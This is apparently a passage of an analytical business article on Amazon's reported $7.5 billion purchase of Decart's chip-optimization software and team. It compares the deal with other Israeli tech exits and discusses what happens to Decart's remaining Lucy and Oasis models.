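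Paying in stages also limits how much Amazon can lose. The price looks high for code that competitors and AI agents are catching up with, but more reasonable for a five-year contract with an unusually capable team.

### Regulatory clearance

The companies have signed the agreement, but the sale has not closed. Amazon said in its statement that closing is subject to the usual conditions, including regulatory approval, but did not name the regulators. In the United States, companies planning a deal of this size, including an asset purchase, normally have to notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information. Since the companies signed on the night of 22 November, a 30-day wait could not end before late December.

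Peddie reported on 30 November that the deal was still awaiting clearance.

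## Where the sale ranks among Israeli technology exits

At a reported $7.5 billion, Decart's sale to Amazon is the fifth-largest sale of an Israeli technology company. The table ranks the largest sales by the price reported when each deal was announced.

| Company | Buyer | Year | Price | Age at sale | Staff | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Google | 2025 | $32 billion | 5 | 1,800 | $18 million |
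| CyberArk | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | $25 billion | 26 | 4,000 | $6 million |
| Mobileye | Intel | 2017 | $15.3 billion | 18 | 660 | $23 million |
| Armis | ServiceNow | 2025 | $7.75 billion | 9 | 950 | $8 million |
| **Decart** | Amazon | 2026 | $7.5 billion | 3 | 100 | $75 million |
| Mellanox | Nvidia | 2019 | $6.9 billion | 20 | 2,600 | $3 million |
| NDS | Cisco | 2012 | $5 billion | 24 | 5,000 | $1 million |
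| Mercury | HP | 2006 | $4.5 billion | 17 | 2,700 | $2 million |
| Chromatis | Lucent | 2000 | $4.5 billion | 2 | 150 | $30 million |

(Staff numbers are approximate. Mercury's is its peak.)

Wiz, CyberArk and Armis sell security software. Mobileye makes driver-assistance systems, and Mellanox made networking chips. The prices of the older deals come mainly from Ynetnews' *Israeli tech’s most lucrative exits*, and the CyberArk and Mobileye prices come from IsraelValley's *Le plus gros rachat de l'histoire de la high-tech en Israël?* (2026).

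Decart stands out more for its young age and small staff than for its price. Amazon paid $75 million per employee, about four times the $17.8 million Google paid for Wiz ($32 billion for 1,800 employees). The gap is partly because Wiz sold subscriptions to large companies and needed many sales and support staff, while Amazon wants only Decart's optimization software and technical team.

Decart took three years and two months from registration to sale. Wiz went "from zero to $32 billion in five years", as Fortune put it, and then waited another year for the deal to close. Wiz gained value faster, averaging $6.4 billion a year against Decart's $2.4 billion. Investors valued Wiz at $10 billion when it was three years old.

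The closest precedent is Chromatis, which developed equipment for sending data over optical fiber. Like Decart, it was very young, and according to Ynetnews it had no significant revenue when Lucent bought it in May 2000. Lucent shut it down a little over a year later, after the dot-com bubble burst. Decart has earned some revenue, and Amazon's staged payments limit its loss if the purchase goes badly. But Chromatis shows that a high price per employee is a poor guide to what the buyer will get.

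### How the rank depends on the rule

Press rankings of these deals don't always agree. When ServiceNow agreed to buy Armis, Ynetnews called it potentially the fourth-largest exit (*ServiceNow to acquire Israeli cybersecurity firm Armis for $7.75 billion*). When the purchase closed, Ynetnews called it the third-largest, after Wiz and CyberArk (*ServiceNow completes $7.7B acquisition of Israel’s Armis, expanding AI-driven security platform*). The later ranking seems to omit Mobileye, which cost Intel twice as much.

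Decart's rank changes a good deal with the rule:

| Rule | Decart's rank |
|---|---|
| Sales only, at the announced price | 5th |
| Stock-market listings count too | About 8th |
| Only companies with their head office in Israel | 3rd |
| Prices adjusted for inflation | About 7th |
| Decart's price discounted for late payment | 6th |
| Completed deals only | Not yet ranked |
| Only sales of a whole company | Not ranked |

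In 2021 the game companies Playtika and ironSource each went public at a valuation of about $11 billion, and the security company SentinelOne at about $9 billion. Counting these listings moves Decart down three places. But a listing's valuation isn't directly comparable to a sale price, because investors in a listing buy only some of the shares.

Decart's rank depends on which companies count as Israeli. Bloomberg's *ServiceNow to Buy Cyber Startup Armis for $7.75 Billion* (2025) describes Armis as based in San Francisco, and Wiz has its head office in New York. Without those two, only CyberArk and Mobileye rank above Decart, which its founders run from Tel Aviv. Counting every company with an Israeli-born founder would lower Decart's rank, because the list would then include SanDisk, the American memory maker that Western Digital agreed to buy for about $19 billion in 2015.

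Adjusted for inflation, the Mellanox and Chromatis sales were both larger than Decart's. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox for $6.9 billion in March 2019, so that price is equivalent to about $9 billion today. Prices have nearly doubled since 2000, which makes the Chromatis price equivalent to about $8.7 billion. Mercury and NDS come close to Decart, at a little over $7 billion each.

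If Amazon paid for Decart in five equal yearly installments, the price would be worth about $5.7 billion today, less than Nvidia paid for Mellanox. Retention pay also complicates the comparison with Armis. Industry sources told Ynetnews that retention grants could take the cost of Armis above $8 billion, so its $7.75 billion price excludes them. Decart's $7.5 billion price seems to include at least some retention pay. If both prices included it, or neither did, Armis would be further ahead.

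A strict list of company sales would leave out Decart because its deal was an asset purchase. That seems too strict, because the founders and investors turn most of their company's value into money. Decart could reasonably stay on the list with a note that its owners keep the rest of the business.

Fifth place is the fairest short answer, as long as the deal closes. Until then, Mellanox holds fifth place among completed sales.

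### Decart's share of a strong year

The Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that supports technology companies, published an analysis of the year's exits on 7 December 2026, based on data from IVC, an Israeli research firm. Exits in 2026 totaled about $33 billion, down from about $77 billion in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Exit celebration*. Xinhua's *Israeli hi-tech exits reach 24.4 bln USD in Q1-Q3* (2026) calls 2026 the second-highest year of the past decade.

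Decart accounts for 23% of the 2026 total ($7.5 billion of $33 billion). The total also includes the sale of Zenity, a security startup, to the American company F5 for about $900 million. Neither deal had closed.

The Jerusalem Post reports that without the Decart and Zenity deals, exits in 2026 came to $24.7 billion, more than in any year from 2016 to 2024. The 2025 total was three times as large, so the article's subheading overstates the result when it says that 2026 beats every year of the past decade even without those deals.

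The article then compares the two years without their exceptional deals, and puts 2025 at about $20 billion without "the Wiz deals". But subtracting Wiz alone leaves $45 billion. To reach $20 billion, CyberArk has to come off as well (77 − 32 − 25 = 20). Removing the same number of deals from each year gives this:

| Deals removed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $77 billion | $33 billion |
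| The largest | $45 billion | $25.5 billion |
| The two largest | $20 billion | About $23 billion, or $18 billion if Armis counts in 2026 |

The last cell is uncertain because Armis is missing from the 2025 total. In May, the Israel Innovation Authority had put 2025 exits at about $84 billion, including $18.5 billion of ordinary acquisitions, $1.6 billion of listings, and the Wiz, CyberArk and Armis deals, announced in 2025 but closed in 2026. The December figure is $7 billion lower, close to the price of Armis.

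The Authority may have moved the Armis sale to 2026, when ServiceNow completed the purchase. That would help explain the very high second-quarter total of $12.8 billion. In mid-June, VC Cafe's *Israeli Startup M&A in H1 2026* (2026) listed the largest sales of the year so far, led by the payments company Payoneer at $2.75 billion. The ten listed deals with stated prices total at most $10.6 billion over nearly six months.

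On the other hand, press reports describe the $33 billion as deals announced in 2026, which should exclude Armis. A large deal or listing in late June could also have filled the gap. Without Armis, the $24.7 billion would shrink to about $17 billion, and the claim that 2026 was the stronger year apart from its giant deals would be wrong.

Other organizations count exits differently. Poalim Tech, a bank's technology arm, counted more than $70 billion for 2025, JNS reports. The accounting firm PwC counted $89.8 billion, according to VC Cafe's *2025 was a banner year for Israeli startup exits*, because it included later sales of companies that had already had an exit. PwC also puts 2021 above $100 billion because of that year's listings, while the Authority's total for 2021 is below $24.7 billion. The Authority probably counts only the money raised in a listing, since its total for all eight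 listings in 2025 was $1.6 billion, and eToro, one of the companies that listed that year, was worth about $4 billion.

### What such sales do for Israel

The sale's immediate benefit to Israel is tax revenue, which should be unusually large for the size of the deal. שחף and ליאור estimate about NIS 6 billion, or 0.80 shekels for each dollar of the price. For Wiz, Ynetnews' *The biggest exit in Israel's history* forecast about NIS 10 billion, or 0.31 shekels per dollar. Decart's ratio is higher mainly because its founders and employees hold about 70% of the shares, whereas Wiz's four founders held about 30%, and foreign funds often owe Israel no tax on their gains.

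Eze Vidra, an investor who writes VC Cafe, argues that exits also return talent, capital and experience to the local industry. Avigdor Willenz, for example, sold the chip company Galileo to Marvell for $2.7 billion and later helped found Annapurna Labs and Habana Labs. Intel bought Habana for $2 billion. Wiz's founders sold an earlier company, Adallom, to Microsoft and worked there for several years before starting Wiz.

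Decart's founders have committed to five years at Amazon, so if they stay, they could not start another company before late 2031. Some Decart employees may leave sooner and start their own companies.

Foreign research centers have had a more mixed effect. The Authority counts 511 multinational companies that have started operating in Israel since 2000. Vidra estimates that at least 40% of the foreign companies that bought Israeli startups in early 2026 already had a significant technology operation there. Such a center can outgrow the company it started from, as Annapurna's did at Amazon. Nvidia had about 5,000 employees in Israel by 2025, roughly twice Mellanox's entire staff when it was sold. But Cisco cut NDS back heavily over the years, laying off many employees, and nothing was left of Chromatis.

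Dean Leitersdorf used to criticize these centers. In an interview quoted by זהוראי, he blamed Google and Facebook for Israel's decline in AI. He said they hired the smartest people to prevent startups from emerging, kept the important problems for Palo Alto, and gave their Israeli staff the dirty work. His own team is now going to a large foreign company, although Annapurna may be the best answer to his complaint, because its engineers in Israel do work central to Amazon.

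Dror Bin, chief executive of the Israel Innovation Authority, warned in its *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026) that moving activity, staff and capital abroad could gradually erode the country's advantage. Private Israeli technology companies had 62% of their employees in Israel in March 2026, down from 69% in 2019. The number of research and development employees in the country fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first decline in a decade. The Authority thinks AI tools may explain part of that decline, so foreign buyers are at most one cause.

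Vidra shares some of this concern and sees Israeli buyers as a remedy. Israeli companies made 49% of the acquisitions of local technology companies in 2025, and decisions are more likely to stay in the country when the buyer is Israeli. That works for smaller startups, but hardly any Israeli company could have paid $7.5 billion for Decart. Its realistic alternatives were selling to another foreign buyer or staying independent.

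Companies can benefit from staying independent longer. Wiz turned down $23 billion from Google in 2024 and accepted $32 billion eight months later. CyberArk and Mellanox each spent about two decades building large businesses before they sold. If they had sold after three years, Israel would probably have missed out on many of the management and sales jobs that came later.

Decart had a weaker case for waiting to sell. Leitersdorf himself forecast that its lead in optimization would probably be short, and its video products faced competition from much larger companies. During Decart's negotiations with Anthropic, Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* reported that the founders had "realized that they had to sell". Israel may lose less from the early sale than it seems, because Decart might never have become another CyberArk.

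The Authority's other concern is slower growth in fundraising. Its chairman, Alon Stopel, said that "today's successes are not a guarantee for tomorrow's successes", because the current exits come from investments made years ago. He had asked for long-term investment instead of compliments at a Globes conference a few days earlier. The Authority expects Israeli technology companies to raise about $17.4 billion in 2026, up 11%, after growth of 28% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. That would still be 40% below the 2021 peak of $29 billion.

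The 11% growth figure may change because companies often report funding rounds late, which raises the totals over time. In May the Authority put 2025 fundraising at $14.6 billion, but growth of 11% to $17.4 billion implies that the 2025 figure has since risen to about $15.7 billion. If the 2026 total rises by the same proportion, it will reach $18.7 billion, and growth will be 19%.

The forecast could also be too high. It assumes that the fourth quarter will match the average of the first three, about $4.3 billion, but by 7 December the Authority had recorded only about $450 million for that quarter. Late reporting probably explains much of the shortfall, but matching the average would take about $3.85 billion more.

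The number of funding rounds is better evidence for Stopel's warning. Globes' *Israeli tech fundraising up 52% in H1 2026* reports 97 rounds in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 140 a quarter in 2019 and 2020. Rounds of up to $10 million, which mostly go to young companies, fell to 301 in 2025, the lowest number in a decade. Large sales may not have caused the decline, and they could help reverse it if founders and employees invest the proceeds in new companies.

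## The parts of Decart that Amazon did not buy

Amazon's purchase appears to leave out Lucy and Oasis, Decart's video and world model families. The models would stay with the existing company and its shareholders, but the founders and the people who built them are due to move to Amazon. By early December, press reports had not mentioned a successor company, a buyer for the models or a date for shutting down the service.

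### Which models the deal leaves out

Dina reports that Amazon is not buying Decart's AI models, according to the unnamed person who told Bloomberg the price. That would exclude both model families. This person's account is the best evidence, because Deutscher, who also says the sale excludes Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3, gives no source and may be relying on Bloomberg.

Two other accounts differ. Huxiu writes that Amazon bought all of Decart's main products except Oasis, but offers no evidence that the deal includes Lucy. It also describes the purchase as completed, although the deal still needs regulatory clearance. Globes treats the deal as a purchase of the whole company.

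Amazon's statement, as Anadolu Ajansı paraphrases it, covers only the optimization technology and the staff, which fits Bloomberg's version best. If Amazon had also bought a live video model that was already on sale, it would probably have said so. The deal therefore very likely excludes both Lucy and Oasis, though the only direct evidence is one anonymous source.

Separating the models from DOS, the software Amazon is buying, may be difficult. Decart's home page, *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, describes Lucy and Oasis as "both powered by DOS". The parameters and training data clearly belong with the models, and the general-purpose compilers with DOS, but the kernels that Decart wrote to run Lucy on Trainium could be counted with either. The contract is not public, so it is unknown whether Decart may keep using those kernels.

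### What else the company holds

| Part of Decart | What is known | Where it probably goes |
|---|---|---|
| Name and brand | No report mentions them | Stay with Decart |
| Developer platform | It was still offering Lucy in late November | Stays, but needs engineers |
| Contracts for Lucy and Oasis | Terms and number of customers are not public | Stay |
| Contracts for DOS | Terms and most customers' names are not public | Move to Amazon, or end |
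| Cash | Decart raised $300 million in May; the balance is not public | Stays |
| Non-technical staff | Amazon mentions only founders, researchers and engineers | Stay, or lose their jobs |
| Legal entity | No report of a plan to close it | Stays with its shareholders |

(The last column follows how asset purchases usually work. The contract could assign any of these differently.)

If Decart has spent $10 million a month since the May funding round, it has about $240 million of that money left. The shareholders could use it to rebuild a team or pay it out to themselves. Decart has not disclosed its revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models could earn enough to cover their costs.

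Non-technical employees who hold shares could still profit from the sale. They would normally be paid for their shares whether or not Amazon offers them a job, so they could receive part of the roughly $450 million that Gilad expects employees to share.

The founders would own about 64% of a company they no longer run. Unless other shareholders have special voting rights, the founders could decide what happens to Lucy and Oasis while working for Amazon, which might not want a competitor to get the models.

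The founders would also have little financial reason to spend much time on the question. If the models sold for $200 million, their share would be $128 million, less than 3% of the $4.8 billion they expect from Amazon. The outside investors have more reason to push for a good price, since they are not moving to Amazon. They include Nvidia and, according to Huxiu, Adobe.

### Who could maintain the models

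Keeping an existing model online takes far fewer people than developing a new one. A small team has to watch the servers, fix security problems, bill customers and block abuse, which is a serious concern for a product that lets people appear on camera as someone else. With good documentation, engineers who did not build Lucy could probably do this work.

A rough calculation suggests that the service could even pay for itself. Suppose 20 people cost $6 million a year, and half of Lucy's spring list price of $72 an hour goes on chips:

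- One stream running around the clock leaves $36 × 8,760 hours = about $315,000 a year.
- Nineteen such streams would cover the team.

If losing DOS doubled the number of chips each stream needed, the chips would cost $72 an hour and leave nothing for salaries. The video might also stop being live, because Lucy 2.5 has 33 milliseconds to produce each frame and at half the speed would manage only 15 frames a second. The right to keep using the optimized code may therefore matter more to Lucy's future than the size of the remaining team.

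Decart could replace some of the lost kernels using open-source tools and AI agents that write and tune such code. But someone would still have to check that a faster kernel doesn't degrade the picture over a long stream.

Improving the models would be much harder. Decart released a new version of Lucy every three or four months in 2026, and each depended on researchers who knew how earlier versions had failed. JD.com's rival model was already public, so without new versions Lucy could lose most of its technical lead within a year.

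The departing researchers will also take their experience to Amazon. Unless the contract forbids it, Amazon could have them build a new video model without buying Lucy. A potential buyer of Lucy would therefore want to know whether its developers might soon be working on a competing model.

### What customers can expect

Until the sale closes, Decart should remain a single company with all three product lines. Developers who use Lucy or Oasis have at least a few weeks to prepare, but no one has publicly promised them service after that.

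If Decart shut down its servers, anyone who had downloaded Lucy Edit or the small version of the first Oasis could keep running it. The newer models run as online services, so applications that depend on them would stop working. Resellers such as fal might be able to keep offering Lucy, depending on their contracts and on whether they hold a copy of the model.

A shopping site could replace Lucy with another video editor, though it would have to test the new model's pictures and delays. A robotics company that had trained driving software in Oasis 3 would have more work, because it would need to check whether the software behaved the same way in another simulator. Oasis 3 was still a preview in November, so probably few companies depend on it completely.

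Decart said it was also working with a larger partner, the American cable company Comcast, to run its models on Nvidia chips closer to viewers and keep delays below 35 milliseconds. Comcast could use the same chips for other companies' models, so it would not lose the whole project if Lucy closed.

In May, Decart announced a commercial agreement and a joint sales effort with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to bring real-time world models to AWS customers. According to CTech, businesses would use the models for media, commerce, advertising, robots and vehicles. Amazon could continue this arrangement without owning Lucy, but neither company has said whether it will.

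Users of DOS face a different problem, because the software is moving to Amazon, which makes its own chips. Huxiu writes that by May Decart had licensed DOS to cloud providers, AI laboratories and operators of the largest data centers. Some of these customers probably compete with Amazon and may not want to show its engineers how their models work or how efficiently their chips run.

Code they already have should keep working if their licenses remain valid, but it will need tuning for each new chip. Amazon has some reason to keep tuning it for Nvidia's chips, since AWS rents out many Nvidia GPUs and earns more when they run efficiently. It has less reason to support Google's TPUs, which mostly run in a competing cloud.

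Amazon has not publicly committed to keep selling DOS for either, and its reported plans concern its own chips. A customer with a good contract might get support until it expires, but should probably now start testing alternatives from Google, Nvidia and startups such as Modular.

### Inflection, Adept and Covariant

Large technology companies have made several deals in which they hired a startup's leaders and licensed its technology without buying its shares. Three from 2024 give some idea of what could happen to Decart.

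| Startup | Who left | What the buyer got | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Two of three founders and most staff, to Microsoft | A license to its models | The chatbot Pi and a small company |
| Adept | Chief executive, other founders and some staff, to Amazon | A license to its technology and some data | A smaller company under its head of engineering |
| Covariant | Three founders and about a quarter of staff, to Amazon | A license to its robotics models | Most staff and the warehouse customers |
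| Decart | All three founders, researchers and engineers, to Amazon | Ownership of DOS | Lucy, Oasis and perhaps the other staff |

Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion to develop Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of their colleagues, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to business customers. It kept Pi online but limited free use.

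By the end of 2024, White had said that Inflection would no longer compete to build the most advanced models. The company bought three small startups and worked on software that businesses could run themselves. Users could still talk to Pi, but the team that had been trying to make it a rival to ChatGPT had left.

Adept was developing AI agents that operate ordinary office software. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, in June 2024. Adept said it would stop training its own large models, which it could no longer easily afford, and concentrate on agent products. There is little public information about its activities or condition over the following two years.

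*Amazon Boosted by Covariant* compares the Adept deal with Amazon's next such deal, made with Covariant in August 2024. Covariant made software that helps robot arms recognize and pick up unfamiliar objects. Amazon had an immediate use for it because its warehouses had hundreds of thousands of mobile robots and robotic arms. Ted Stinson, previously Covariant's chief operating officer, became chief executive of the remaining company, and one founder, Tianhao Zhang, stayed. The company said it would continue to serve its customers in retail and other industries. How well it had done by 2026 is also unclear.

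Pieter Abbeel, one of the founders who left, soon moved beyond warehouse robots. Amazon put him in charge of its research on frontier models in December 2025, about 16 months after the deal (Fortune, 2025). Decart's founders could also end up working on Amazon's video or world models, even though Amazon is hiring them for their work on chips.

In all three cases the startup kept its technology, because the buyer only licensed it. Decart is selling DOS, the software that makes its remaining products fast, outright, so it will need Amazon's permission to keep using it. Decart also seems likely to lose all its founders and nearly all its engineers, which makes it more like Inflection than Covariant.

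Decart's one advantage over Inflection is that its investors stand to make several times their money from the sale, whereas Inflection's reportedly got back only a little more than they had put in. Decart's owners can therefore afford to keep the models online for a while, give them away, or close them.

### The possible outcomes

Decart could use its remaining cash to hire new managers and engineers. This would be the best result for users who want new versions, but good researchers might hesitate to join a company whose founders had just left. They would probably ask for a large part of its shares, which would reduce the current owners' stakes. A team that only maintained the service would be easier to recruit.

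Decart could sell the models. Adobe could use Lucy in its video editing software, and Nvidia could learn something from Oasis for its own simulators. Both companies own shares in Decart. But Nvidia has a driving model, Adobe has its own video models, and neither has announced an interest in buying Decart's. A buyer would pay more if some of the original engineers stayed and if the sale included a license to use DOS.

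Decart could openly release the models' parameters and code so that anyone could run them, as it has done with smaller models. Users would no longer depend on Decart's servers, but they would need their own chips, and the release would presumably not include DOS. Decart would also lose control over how people used Lucy to imitate others on live video.

Decart could keep ownership of Lucy and license it to Amazon, which could offer it through its cloud. In exchange, Decart could get the right to run the models on DOS. The two companies could build on their joint sales agreement from May, and the engineers who know Lucy best would already be at Amazon, though they would have to find time for it alongside their work on chips.

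Decart could close. It would stop taking new customers, give existing ones a few months' notice and distribute the remaining cash. This would take the least effort from founders who are about to start other jobs.

What remains of Decart seems most likely to be sold or eventually closed. To stay independent in the long term, it would need new researchers and access to software it no longer owns, and its majority owners would be working elsewhere. If Amazon had wanted Lucy badly, it could probably have included it in the purchase. The owners may first maintain the models for a short time to preserve their value while looking for a buyer.

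### Are world models losing favor?

Huxiu sees the exclusion as a sign of falling confidence in at least one type of world model. It first cites World Labs, a startup founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which agreed in September 2026 to sell itself to AMD for a reported $8.2 billion. Li became AMD's chief scientist. Two months later, Decart's founders joined Amazon, which also makes chips. Amazon did not buy their world models.

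The article divides the field in two. Explicit world models produce a visible scene, as Oasis and World Labs' software do. Latent-space models try to predict what will happen using a compressed internal description, without having to draw it. AMI, the startup founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, follows the second approach. (Oasis also works with compressed frames, but it expands each one into a picture.)

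According to Huxiu, AMD's price for World Labs set a reference point for the value of explicit models. World Labs had tried most of the obvious markets. It released Marble, a product for games, film effects and virtual reality, in late 2025, bought the robot-simulation company SceniX in July 2026, and announced a new model, Atlas, in early September. Decart may have lowered its own expectations after such a prominent company chose to sell.

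That may be true of Decart, but the $8.2 billion AMD paid for World Labs suggests that buyers are still interested. World Labs was valued at over $1 billion when it launched publicly in 2024, before it had a product. AMD paid about eight times as much two years later, although some of the increase reflects the cash World Labs had raised since. The price also includes Li and her team, so we can't tell from it what the models alone were worth.

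World Labs is an imperfect comparison for Decart because it focuses on reconstructing 3D scenes, whereas Decart's models generate a stream of images without an underlying 3D representation. A game developer can import a 3D scene into existing software, but an Oasis session needs a model running the whole time.

Investors have also kept funding the field. Huxiu reports that World Labs and AMI each raised $1 billion in the first half of 2026, and that General Intuition and Embo, two startups founded in 2025, each announced more than $100 million in the second half. The first-half rounds show only that investors were confident before the World Labs sale, and the later rounds may have been largely agreed by then. Still, they make a general collapse in confidence unlikely.

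Amazon had several reasons to leave out Decart's models. It wanted better software for its chips and already had its own Nova models, including some for video. Decart models such as Lucy and Oasis would have brought customers to support and possible disputes over training data or the imitation of real people. Buying less may also make regulatory approval easier, though neither company has given this as a reason.

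The founders' decision is more revealing. Dean Leitersdorf had once called optimization a cash cow and said he wanted to build a trillion-dollar company, but his team is now moving to Amazon to work on optimization. He may have concluded that Decart was unlikely to win in world models, where it competed with Google and Nvidia and had disclosed no revenue from Oasis.

But even an optimist could have sold at this price. Suppose he thought Decart had a 10% chance of becoming worth $50 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Those would be remarkable odds for a three-year-old company, but the expected value would be $5 billion, well below Amazon's $7.5 billion. Payment over five years narrows the gap, but Amazon's money would still be much less risky.

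The exclusion is therefore weak evidence about world models in general and somewhat stronger evidence about Decart's prospects with them. Outsiders could learn more from the price of any later sale of Lucy or Oasis, though a low price could partly reflect the loss of the engineers and DOS.
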